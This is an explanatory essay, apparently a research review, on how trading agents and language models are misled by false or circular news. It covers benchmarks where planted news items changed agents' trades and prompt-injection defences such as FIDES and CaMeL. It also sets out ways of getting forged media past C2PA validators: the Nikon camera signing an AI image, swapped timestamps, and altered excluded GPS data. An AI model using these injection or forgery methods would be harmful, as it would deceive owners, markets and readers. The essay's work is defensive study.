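Some models identified weak sourcing when asked about it but did not apply that judgement when assessing claims. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak cases when asked directly about the sources. When it wrote a summary and then answered from that summary alone, it called 76 of the 100 claims established. Attaching its own verdict on the sources to the summary reduced this to three. GPT-4o-mini treated 22 of 30 weakly sourced claims as established even when given the full map of citations, but none when told that the claim had a single weak origin.

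This suggests a division of labour, in which a capable model judges the sources once and cheaper models follow its verdict. When given correct verdicts, four OpenAI models that otherwise laundered heavily accepted none of the weak claims and all of the controls. They followed incorrect verdicts just as readily, presenting the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases where a weaker model had wrongly certified the sources as independent. The arrangement therefore depends on how accurately the first model judges the sources.

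Other experiments differ on how much repetition alone sways a model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models heavily discount exact repeats. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that paraphrased repeats, which are closer to how news outlets copy each other, can still change answers. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) compared several publishers who relied on one source with a single publisher who issued the same number of reports. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrongly treated the claim as verified in 78.3% of cases with several publishers and 75.0% with one, which is too close to count as a difference. But the rate with one publisher was already so high that there was little room for several publishers to raise it.

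Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real, documented cases of circular reporting, including false claims that began as unsourced edits to Wikipedia. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented one, though Opus had an advantage because it sometimes recalled that a claim was false. When the researchers added a page that exposed the error, GPT-4o-mini presented only one claim as established. In ten of the cases, they instead added the original unsourced edit, and GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven of the claims, treating the edit as another source that agreed.

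The invented scenarios are easier than the web in one respect, because their pages always show whom they cite. A real agent would have to work out who copied whom from links, dates and similar wording, any of which may be missing. Signatures wouldn't reveal the copying, since five publishers could each validly sign their own version of the same guess. An agent can corroborate a claim without signatures, but it still has to trace the claim to its origin, which is provenance in the ordinary sense of the word.

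### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

A false headline about American tariffs shows how quickly a single error can seem to come from several separate sources. Donald Trump had announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, and stock markets had been falling since. At about 8:30 a.m. New York time on Monday 7 April, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. According to NPR (2025), Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide".

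CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reconstructs what happened next. At 10:11, an X account called Hammer Capital, with about 1,000 followers, posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China. At 10:13, Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 800,000 followers and no connection to the news agency, posted the same words. By 10:15, CNBC's presenters were reading the headline on air, while one said they were still trying to find its source. CNBC soon presented it as fact in an on-screen banner. At 10:19, Reuters sent an alert that cited CNBC.

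Share prices moved before most of this had happened. The S&P 500 rose from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. It added $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 as the White House denied the story. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) adds that the White House told CNBC the report was "fake news" and that the index closed down 0.2%.

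An agent that looked for corroboration at 10:20 would have found it in two X accounts, a television channel, an international news agency and a soaring market. None of this required hacking or a forged signature. Reuters did issue the alert, so an agent that accepted signed reports from established news agencies could have bought shares on it. An agent that relied only on the White House for tariff news would not have bought.

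A good check of the evidence would also have kept the agent from acting. Reuters cited CNBC, which attributed the remark to Hassett, but his interview was already on record and his answer did not support the headline. Tracing the claim to that interview was more useful than finding ten more outlets that repeated it.

Nobody established where the headline began, even afterwards. Walter Bloomberg claimed to have seen it first on Reuters, and Hammer Capital cited Reuters and CNBC as its sources. But Reuters' alert came eight minutes after Hammer Capital's post. Hammer Capital also said trading desks had been passing the headline around since 10:09. The market's rise from 10:08 fits that account, but shares were already recovering from their early lows, so the headline may not explain the whole rise.

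Two days later, Trump did pause the tariffs. CBS News' *Stocks soar after Trump pauses "reciprocal tariffs" on most countries* reports a 90-day pause with a reduced rate of 10% for most countries, and a 9.5% rise in the S&P 500, its largest in a day since October 2008. ABC News' *S&P 500 soars 9.5% to one of its biggest gains since WWII* (2025) notes that Trump raised tariffs on China further. The policy therefore closely matched the false headline.

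This coincidence shows a weakness in Schlichtkrull's advice to consult old fact-checks. On 8 April, Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, rated the claim about Hassett false and found no credible report that the administration had publicly considered a pause. The rating remained correct because it concerned what Hassett had said on Monday. But an agent that carelessly matched it to Wednesday's news would have dismissed a true announcement as a hoax. An earlier fact-check is useful only if the agent also notices its date and the exact claim it covers.

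### How long a check takes

Schlichtkrull accepts that extra searches make an agent slower and more expensive, so his method starts by choosing which claims are worth checking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the winning system in a fact-checking contest that allowed an average of 60 seconds per claim on a single graphics processor. The system took 54 seconds and scored 33%, while the fastest entry took seven seconds and scored 20%. These scores are lower than the accuracy figures above because a claim counted only if the system reached the right verdict and found sound evidence for it.

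Better hardware would shorten those times, but a live web search, which Ullrich and Drchal's system did not have to make, would lengthen them. An agent that manages one person's savings can wait a minute, but on 7 April the market was surging a minute after the first post that CNN found.

The longer delay comes from waiting for reliable evidence to appear. At 10:11 the only useful evidence was the interview. By 10:19 much more had been published, but most of it was wrong, so an agent that waited a few minutes for corroboration would have been worse off than one that checked immediately. Reuters did not formally withdraw its alert until 12:28, and Czopek's fact-check appeared the next day. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that verification is slow partly because the original source of a claim is often hard to find.

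A correction also has to reach everything that relied on the error. In Boots's experiment, agents that received a correction made invalid decisions in 14.4% of cases. When the correction also named the later reports based on the faulty source, the rate fell to 8.1%, and the agents repaired 36 of 63 reports instead of 16.

The wait is longest when a claim is new and few people can confirm it. Schlichtkrull gives the example of charity appeals after a disaster, when donors want to act at once but reliable information about the charities is not yet online. The overnight arrest is similar. The portfolio agent can search the web in under a minute, but a second reporter may not call the police for hours, and a faster model wouldn't shorten that wait.

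## The case for limiting the action instead

While the portfolio agent waits for a second reporter to call the police, it could take a limited step, such as selling a few shares, canceling a planned purchase or waking its owner. On this view, an agent should need stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. An unsigned post may justify a step that is small or easy to reverse, but selling the whole holding would require a court record or a company filing.

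The case for limiting the action is that the other two approaches can fail. A false claim can carry a valid signature, and on 7 April 2025 several news organisations repeated the same error within minutes. If some false claims will pass any check, the owner's loss depends on what the agent is allowed to do after accepting one. Wang and Saxena add that a person who saw the arrest report might hesitate, look for another source or simply be away from the desk, and that delegating the decision removes these delays. Limiting the action restores some of that delay.

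### Two limits on a trade

Wang and Saxena propose capping the fraction of the portfolio that any single unattested item, one that no issuer has vouched for, can change. Larger trades require stronger evidence. They also propose that the agent track its confidence in each claim and trade less when it has little confidence in the source, instead of switching all at once from holding to selling.

Suppose the portfolio is worth $10,000, of which $3,000 is in the company whose chief executive is supposedly in custody, and the owner has set the cap at 2% of the portfolio. On the strength of the post alone, the agent may sell $200 of shares. If the post is true, assume that the agent sells before the shares fall by 20%. If it is false, assume that the agent sells after a 5% dip and buys back once the price has recovered. Ignoring fees and taxes, the owner loses these amounts:

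| What the agent does | Post is true | Post is false |
|---|---|---|
| Sells all $3,000 | $0 | $150 |
| Sells $200 | $560 | $10 |
| Holds | $600 | $0 |

The cap removes most of the damage from a false report, but also most of the benefit of acting early on a true one. With a cap this tight, the agent does almost the same as one that waits for a signature. A looser cap would increase both the benefit and the damage, so the right level depends on how often such reports turn out to be true.

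If the agent scaled the trade to its confidence instead, it might assign 10% confidence to the unknown account and sell a tenth of the holding, or $300. This adapts better to the evidence, but it works only if the confidence figure is accurate. A model that a named authority can sway, like the one Wang and Saxena tested, would probably also assign high confidence to a well-written fake. A cap depends only on whether an issuer has vouched for the item, which ordinary software can check.

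Wang and Saxena's benchmark includes an example defence that combines the two ideas. It computes a trust score between 0 and 1 from the agent's market data, a table of companies and the agreement among sources, then sets the cap in proportion to the score. They report no results for this defence or for either limit alone.

Their main measure would also fail to show the benefit of a cap, because it scores a forced sale of $200 the same as one of $3,000. In 95% of the 2,730 successful attacks in their main test, the false item changed the action itself, for example from hold to sell. A cap would leave nearly all of those changes in place but make them smaller.

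The closest thing to a test of caution is a follow-up in which the agent was told to trade aggressively, moderately or conservatively. False items changed 70% of its decisions in the aggressive mode, 55% in the moderate one and 28% in the conservative one. In the conservative mode, they never changed its decisions on three stocks it had planned to leave alone, but they changed 70% of its decisions on two it had planned to buy. The mode was only an instruction in the prompt, which the model could follow loosely or ignore, so a limit enforced by software might have quite different effects.

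A cap on each item also doesn't stop the effects of repeated false items from adding up. Fifteen false posts would lead the agent to sell the whole $3,000 holding, $200 at a time. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, repeated false good news deepened the account's largest fall from its peak by 7.9 percentage points on average, even though the account ended with more money. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover everything the agent does on unattested evidence about one event, or over one day. Wang and Saxena describe the limit only for single items.

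### Other models between the report and the trade

Wang and Saxena measured one defence, which places other models between the news and the trading decision. They tried three arrangements, each ending with the same trading agent. In the first, a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to the trader. In the second, three analysts separately study the company's finances, its price chart and market sentiment, and an aggregator cross-checks their assessments before the trader acts. In the third, a debate, three analysts give their views, discuss them over two rounds and hand the whole record to the trader.

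Each arrangement was tested five times on eight stocks, with one false item of each of five kinds. The single agent's rate is higher here than the 62% in the main test because the items and stocks are different.

| Arrangement | Differs from the single agent's normal decision | Differs from its own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain with a risk reviewer | 28% | 31% |
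| Aggregator and three analysts | 9% | 10% |
| Debate among three analysts | 74% | 84% |

The last column compares each arrangement with how it behaved when no false item was added, because a group of models that hardly ever trades would seem resistant to fake news even if it hadn't detected any. By this measure, the aggregator still did best by far, and the debating group did worse than the single agent.

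In every run, the false story remained in the output of at least one intermediate model. The aggregator gave the trader a hedged assessment instead of removing the story, and the trader usually did not act on it. A filter checking only the incoming news would have received the same text in all three arrangements.

Wang and Saxena say debate failed because the discussion itself turned one false item into an apparent consensus. The trader acted because three analysts agreed. All three had read the same feed, so their agreement was one piece of evidence counted three times, like the five web pages that lead back to one anonymous guess.

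That can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts who reported to the aggregator also shared a feed. But they did not persuade one another, and the aggregator compared their separate assessments with the real market indicators. The traders also received a summary in one case and the full discussion, including the false story, in the other. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered most.

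The exact rates varied widely between tests. In the main comparison, vague claims about market sentiment changed 38% of the single agent's decisions and 20% of the debating group's. In a separate test on six stocks, a claim of this kind changed 83% of the single agent's decisions and 97% of the group's.

A more serious gap is that the tests included no real shocks. Wang and Saxena put the aggregator's false alarm rate at about zero, but they measured it on ordinary feeds, where only one of the eight stocks led to a trade. An aggregator that hedges every startling report would also stop the agent from acting on a real arrest. Some of the drop from 75% to 9% may therefore come from reluctance to act on any surprising news, true or false.

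### A fixed procedure

An agent's design can also limit its trades without extra models. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent that chooses its own tools and steps with one that always follows the same stages of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index over one October. The prices were real, but the researchers replaced some of the news with invented crises and breakthroughs.

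| | Free agent, real news | Free agent, fake news | Fixed procedure, fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return over the month | 11.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Largest fall from peak | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Average share of money invested | 84% | 69% | 27% |
| Largest single holding at any time | 80% | 77% | 19% |

The fixed procedure kept most of the money in cash and spread the rest, so no invented story could do much harm. Yan and colleagues caution that its decisions still followed the fake news, and that it was stable because of its structure, not because it could resist misinformation. Someone who favours limiting actions could fully accept this, since the aim is to make a deceived agent less dangerous.

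The evidence for smaller swings is stronger than the evidence for smaller losses. The fake-news comparison doesn't include a run of the fixed procedure with honest news. In another experiment, an undisturbed run of the procedure earned only 0.9%, less than it earned with the fake news. One month of trading is too short to determine how much the false stories cost it.

In another test, the researchers altered the fixed agent's view of its account so that it always appeared to hold shares. The agent kept selling shares it no longer had, built up an ever larger bet on falling prices, and lost 61% of its money in a rising market. A cap set as a fraction of the portfolio would also fail if it relied on a wrong figure from the agent, so the software that enforces it needs the broker's own records.

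### Labels that follow the data

A cap on unattested items also requires software to track which decisions rely on them, even after a model has summarised the items and mixed them with other material. Information-flow control is an established computer security method for doing this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

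FIDES gives every piece of data a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. Anything that a model derives from several pieces of data is trusted only if all of them are. A consequential tool call has a label *ℓ*₀ for the choice of tool and labels *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ for the details the model fills in, such as the stock and the quantity. Under the basic policy, the call goes ahead only if

*ℓ*₀ ⊔ *ℓ*₁ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ = T,

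where the operation ⊔ returns U as soon as one label is U. Once the portfolio agent has read the post, any sale it decides on carries the label U, and the software blocks it. The model cannot talk its way past the rule, because the software does not consult it.

This stops hidden commands and false facts, but it also stops true ones. In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never when the policies were in force. But with no attack under way, the policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%, often because the task required it to follow instructions in a file. FIDES raised this to 52.5% by storing untrusted text in variables that the main model can pass to a tool without reading.

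But an agent that trades on news has to learn something from it, and FIDES allows this through a second model, which has no tools. This model reads the hidden text and answers in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A policy may then allow the answer to influence a consequential action, because a single yes or no is too short to contain a command. In the paper's example, the agent asks whether an email requests a meeting and, if so, creates a calendar entry. But if the portfolio agent asked whether police had arrested the chief executive, the false post would produce a "yes", which would be enough for the attack to succeed.

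CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that Louck and colleagues tested on software packages, has a similar weakness. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), one model turns the owner's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from web pages and emails. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. Planted text can't reach the planning model, but it can change a value. If the program contains the step "sell if there has been an arrest", a false report of an arrest can satisfy the condition. Whether the sale goes through then depends on the policy. In Louck and colleagues' tests, the strict policy blocked every legitimate choice and the permissive one let every attack succeed.

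Labels work better when the danger is in the details of an action rather than the reason for it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would block payment of a forged invoice with a new account number. But a false message that a supplier has delivered the goods could still trigger a payment the owner had set up in advance, because the rule covers whom the agent pays and how much, but not why.

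A password cannot be capped at 2%, so it needs a different kind of limit. FIDES has a separate rule that data may go only to people with permission to read it. Even if an impostor from the "support desk" convinced the agent completely, the software would still block it from sending the password. This is probably the best case for limiting actions, because the protection does not depend on anyone detecting the lie. *Flowsh* (2026) brings both rules to a shell, the command line through which many agents run programs.

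### What developers ask of their models

Companies that train models also publish guidance on untrusted content, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version, from 2024, which classed quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default and required models to treat any instructions in them as "information rather than instructions to follow". This rule addresses prompt injection but does little about the arrest report, which a model would already treat as information.

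The Spec's chain of command also doesn't determine whose facts an agent should believe. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users when they conflict. The same document says agents should carefully control their real-world side effects when they fill in details on their own. This is closer to limiting actions, as is the recommendation in the October 2025 Spec (OpenAI, 2025) to reduce the impact of errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds.

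OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that it adds a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution it uses to train its Claude models. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *Claude's Constitution* likewise concedes that Claude may not always live up to the document's ideals. An owner who wants a firm limit therefore has to set it outside the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* also observes that an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a tool with too many permissions, and describes deciding what Claude can and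 can't do as the user's most direct form of control.

Commercial agents already work partly this way. OpenAI's dots, for example, are agents that run continuously on their own computers. Users define what a dot may do by itself, and a separate check takes place before it acts, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, September 2026).

### Many small trades in one direction

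The main objection to a cap is that it protects the owner who sets it but may not protect everyone else. If 10,000 agents like the one in Wang and Saxena's simulation, each with $20,000 to spend, read the same false good news, each would commit about $16,000 without a cap, for a total of about $160 million. A 2% cap would reduce that to $400 each, or $4 million in total. But the agents would still all buy the same shares at the same moment, and 400,000 capped agents would bring the total back to $160 million.

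Such a wave could feed on itself, as in the cascade that Franklin and colleagues describe. Wang and Saxena add that a wave of selling can set off stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a certain level. Late in the day, a burst of orders could distort the closing price, which funds use to value their holdings. These claims are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

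Wang and Saxena do not say how much caps would help, but they expect the effect on prices to grow faster than the number of agents once orders arrive within a few seconds of each other. If the effect also grows faster than the size of the orders, cutting each order to a fortieth would reduce the effect by more than a factor of forty, and other traders could absorb what remained more easily.

The reply is weaker if agents treat the share price as evidence. Suppose the false post is the one about the arrest. Thousands of small sales push the price down, and an agent that takes the fall as confirmation of the news seems to have stronger evidence. Its cap would then loosen and allow a larger sale, just when the cap was needed.

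Requiring signatures has an advantage here because it would keep all of these agents out of the trade as long as nobody could forge the signature. Tight enough caps could shrink the wave of selling further. But an owner protecting a $3,000 holding has little reason to give up early sales for the sake of the wider market, so brokers or regulators would probably have to set those caps.

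## Can signed media be forged?

A forger can get a false picture past a validator without breaking the signature's cryptography. Researchers have made a camera sign an image it never took, changed parts of a file that the signature does not cover, and found validators that still accept certificates the issuer has revoked. An agent that waits for a signature before it trades could still be wrong in each of these cases.

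*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough examination of C2PA's security so far. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one works at the US National Security Agency. Neal Krawetz runs the forensics company Hacker Factor and has evaluated C2PA since its launch in 2021, according to UMBC. He also develops forensic software, which is another way of checking pictures, but many of the team's examples come from validators that anyone can try. The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of C2PA's certification scheme. They also used formal methods, which model a protocol mathematically to work out what an attacker could do to it.

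### Five security goals

In Golaszewski and colleagues' reading, C2PA claims only two security goals. They add three more that they consider essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | Who set it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA | A validator detects tampering with the credentials |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA | A validator detects changes to the file, except in parts the signer excluded |
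| Timestamp agreement | The researchers | The signing tool and the validator agree on the time of signing |
| Validator consistency | The researchers | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists give the same verdict |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers | A validator detects a change to any part of the file |

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. C2PA never promised the last three, so missing them is a gap in the design, but missing the first two would mean that it fails to provide what it promised.

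Most of the evidence for the broken promise concerns certificate revocation. Validators do not have to check whether an authority has withdrawn a certificate, so someone with a compromised key can alter a file, sign it again and pass validation. This defeats all five goals. But a forger without a compromised key still can't change the pixels of a signed photograph and keep the original signature valid.

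### The camera that signed an AI image

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign pictures under the C2PA standard. A photographer, Adam Horshack, soon found a flaw, and Nikon confirmed it on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack first demonstrated the flaw with a signed image that had come from a camera without credentials. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got his Z6III to put its genuine signature on an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug dressed as an airline pilot.

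Nikon told its users in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service, and that pictures already signed could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Early users who had photographed real events lost their credentials too. Even after the suspension, a camera that already held a certificate could go on signing until its owner next synchronised it with Nikon's online service.

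Revoking a certificate has no effect unless validators check for the revocation. Code for this check existed, but PetaPixel found that the available tools did not run it by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his images correctly failed. heise online's *Photo news* likewise reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified pictures. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used open-source validator to make the check automatic.

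Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, tested the AI image again months later. Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Both tools had passed C2PA's certification, but neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. An agent's decision would have depended on which tool its developer had installed.

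C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is for the validator to query the certificate authority about a particular certificate, which can reveal that somebody is looking at that signer's content. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer revocation lists, which the specification forbids. A validator would download the whole list and look up the certificate itself, so the authority would not learn which certificate was being checked.

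C2PA recommends that the signing tool fetch the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, either at signing or later. The stored status proves that the certificate was in good standing when the tool recorded it. It would not have exposed the pug image, because Nikon revoked the certificate after the camera had signed the image, and a forger has no reason to update the status.

### Dates, places and expiry

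The date on a signed file is less secure than the picture. An independent timestamp protects the signature, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone could replace the timestamp without detection because nothing in the signed data refers back to it. They altered the timestamp on one image, and a public validator displayed the new date with no hint that it might not be the original. They also found that certified validators may accept conflicting timestamps.

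A false date could seriously mislead an agent that trades on news. Suppose the agent is checking a report that a company's chief executive was arrested last night. A genuine photograph of the executive entering a police station as a witness three years ago is no evidence of that, but with a recent date it would seem to confirm the arrest.

Location data has a different weakness. The specification lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash so that, for example, a photographer can later remove a picture's location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS coordinates in an excluded part. When the researchers changed the coordinates, a certified validator displayed the false location and showed no warning.

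The validator was right under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, which counts a file as valid if nobody has modified "the portions of the asset that are covered by content bindings" (C2PA, 2026). But a program that receives a location together with the word "valid" could easily treat the location as validated. Golaszewski and colleagues want the signature to cover the whole file, with additional signatures to record any later removal. Version 2.3 instead added more support for exclusions, according to its list of changes.

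An unaltered file can also fail validation. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates. They note that US rules require officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep some financial records for 25 months.

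According to C2PA, a publisher can prevent this with a trusted timestamp, and can add one later if the certificate is still valid. But the researchers managed to replace that kind of timestamp. Certificate expiry hardly affects an agent that trades on this morning's news, but it could mislead one that checks an old signed contract before making a payment.

### What certification covers

Since June 2025, C2PA has run a conformance programme for signing tools, validators and certificate authorities. An applicant signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product follows the specification, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA tells buyers that a listing is "an independent signal" that the product implements the standard correctly.

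Golaszewski and colleagues disagree. They found that certification depends largely on what companies report about their own products, and that no one examines how the products work or checks their source code. They also found that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. C2PA's 2025 white paper is consistent with this, since the security document it describes in detail applies to signing tools. The researchers studied version 0.1 of the programme, and C2PA may have tightened it since. But two certified validators returned opposite results for the Nikon image, so certification evidently did not guarantee consistency.

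The programme's security levels look more useful. Before issuing a certificate, the authority reviews how well a signing product protects its key and the system around it, then records a level in the certificate. Software could use the level to tell whether a signature was made in a well-protected environment or on a device that is easier to compromise.

C2PA appears to have published no direct reply to the analysis. In a white paper published before it, C2PA answered earlier critics by pointing to the long record of the certificates it uses, but Golaszewski and colleagues accept the underlying cryptography and criticise how C2PA has put it together.

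The changes in version 2.3 are a better answer. C2PA (2026) promised "stronger security" through updates to validation and tamper detection. A manifest can now state which version of the specification its maker used. The researchers had named missing version numbers as one cause of contradictory verdicts. C2PA also clarified how validators should handle responses about revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns.

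The researchers call C2PA a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for high-stakes uses, giving financial disclosures as their first example. The evidence supports this if "rely on" means letting a signature alone authorise a large trade. Signatures still have some value, because faking the arrest photograph with a recognised signature is much harder than typing a post about the arrest. The researchers suggest combining C2PA with fact-checking, reputation services and links to the original source.

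### Making real media look fake

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but its own researchers are also cautious. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) studied what they call reversal attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine.

The first kind can work without any false statements. If someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph, the tool may truthfully record that AI modified it. A validator that displays only "AI-modified" then casts doubt on a photograph that is authentic in every way that matters. An agent with a rule against AI-made evidence would reject it.

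In the second kind, a forger gives an AI image a record identifying it as a camera photo and signs the record with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this only if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. The Nikon case shows that a forger may not need to steal a certificate.

Young and colleagues recommend that validators show where a picture was edited, along with a thumbnail of the original. A person could see at a glance that someone had retouched a patch of sky. An agent would have to compare the images and decide whether the edit changes their meaning, the kind of judgement that a signature was supposed to make unnecessary.

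They also worked out when a validator could be highly confident. They assumed that a company generates and signs the media in a secure cloud system, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint and links all three. Allowing for attacks and errors, they found 60 possible combinations of results from the three checks. Only 20 of these justify high confidence, and all 20 come down to two situations:

1. The manifest is present, a trusted party signed it, and its hash matches the file.
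2. The manifest is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

The numbers count types of outcome, not how often each would occur. Both situations require an exact match, so Young and colleagues classify a recompressed photograph as a low-confidence result even if its watermark leads to the right manifest. They suggest that validation tools should show the public only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators.

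Even a high-confidence result shows only that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues vouch for the accuracy of those statements only when Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing took place online.

In their view, an ordinary offline camera cannot reach this standard unless its maker builds in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the signing process. A validator may therefore offer stronger assurance about a picture that Microsoft's AI generated than about a press photograph of a real event. This is a problem for an agent that needs a press photograph as evidence of an arrest.

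They expect advanced attackers, such as governments, to defeat signatures, watermarks and fingerprints even when companies implement all three as well as possible. They also describe attacks that overload a validation service, possibly just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. An agent that must have a valid result before acting would be stuck until the service recovered, and one that acted without the check would be exposed to forged media just as the campaign began.

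### When the signature and the watermark disagree

Signatures and watermarks are checked by separate software, though companies often present them as two layers of protection. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict. They generated 500 images with an AI model and gave each a watermark identifying it as synthetic. They then signed the images with manifests that recorded only an edit in a photo editor and didn't mention AI, an omission the specification allows.

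All 500 manifests passed the cryptographic check, and the watermark was still detectable in every image. The researchers also submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, the public website that C2PA recommends for checking files. The site, which did not check for the watermark, described the image as AI-generated when it had an honest manifest and as human-edited when it had the misleading one.

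The researchers had made their own certificate, so the site warned that it did not recognise the issuer. An agent that required C2PA's "trusted" result would have rejected these images. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a recognised editing tool would remove the warning but not the contradiction. This seems likely, but they did not test it.

The proposed check reads both the manifest and the watermark, and raises an alarm when a valid manifest doesn't mention AI but the watermark shows that AI was used. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 whose manifest and watermark contradicted each other. Of those 2,000, 1,500 had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

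The perfect score overstates how well the method would work in practice. The researchers added the watermark themselves, used a single robust type and knew what to look for. The test set contained no signed photographs from real cameras, so it can't show how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine one. The check also fails if a forger removes the watermark or uses an image generator that never adds one. It would mostly catch careless forgers, but running a second detector takes little effort, so it may still be worthwhile.

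The result exposes a problem with Young and colleagues' procedure. Their flowchart lets a validator stop without looking for a watermark once it finds an intact manifest from a trusted signer and a matching hash. This is reasonable for checking whether the file has changed since signing, but a validator used to check whether the picture shows something real would miss the contradictory evidence.

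### What "valid" and "invalid" leave out

Suppose the portfolio agent runs the police-station photograph through its validator. If the agent acts on a result of "valid" instead of requiring "trusted", it will accept a certificate that a stranger made at home, like the one Nemecek and colleagues used.

The specification counts a manifest as valid only if the validator has not rejected the certificate as revoked. If the validator never checks for revocation, the manifest meets this condition by default. The agent therefore sees the same result whether the validator checked and found no problem or did not check at all.

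Requiring a "trusted" status would exclude files signed with home-made certificates. But a recognised product could still sign the wrong picture, and someone could still change a date or location that the signature doesn't secure, misleading the agent about when or where a recognised camera took the picture.

An "invalid" result is as easy to misread as a "valid" one. It may mean that someone altered the photograph, but it may also mean that a certificate expired, as apparently happened in Arizona, or that a manufacturer withdrew all its customers' certificates, including those of honest customers. In each case, the agent can no longer rely on the signature, but it has gained no evidence that the event never happened. An agent that treated "invalid" as "fake" could dismiss a genuine photograph of an arrest, and anyone could discredit the picture by damaging its credentials.

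The C2PA specification defines separate codes that validators can return for an intact signature, a certificate within its validity period, a revoked certificate and a trusted signer. A certificate can also carry its security level. An agent could read all of these codes for every file, which few people would do, but it loses that advantage if its developer reduces them to a single yes or no.

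## Can official channels and price feeds be trusted?

An agent that can't rely on a photograph's credentials could instead check the company's website, a regulator's filing system or the share price. Each of these sources has weak points. Intruders have taken over genuine accounts, fraudsters have filed takeover bids in the names of invented companies, a news agency has relayed a forged press release, and a trader has pushed up a price that a feed then reported accurately. A signature would have stopped only some of these deceptions.

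### Hijacked accounts

In April 2013, a false post about explosions at the White House appeared on the Associated Press's Twitter account at 1:07 p.m. New York time, according to KQED. The S&P 500 fell by about $136 billion, a figure that Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* attributes to Reuters. It is therefore an estimate from market data, not the finding of a regulator or a court. Prices soon recovered, so the loss was mostly on paper. The people who really lost money were those who sold during the fall, as a fast trading agent might have done.

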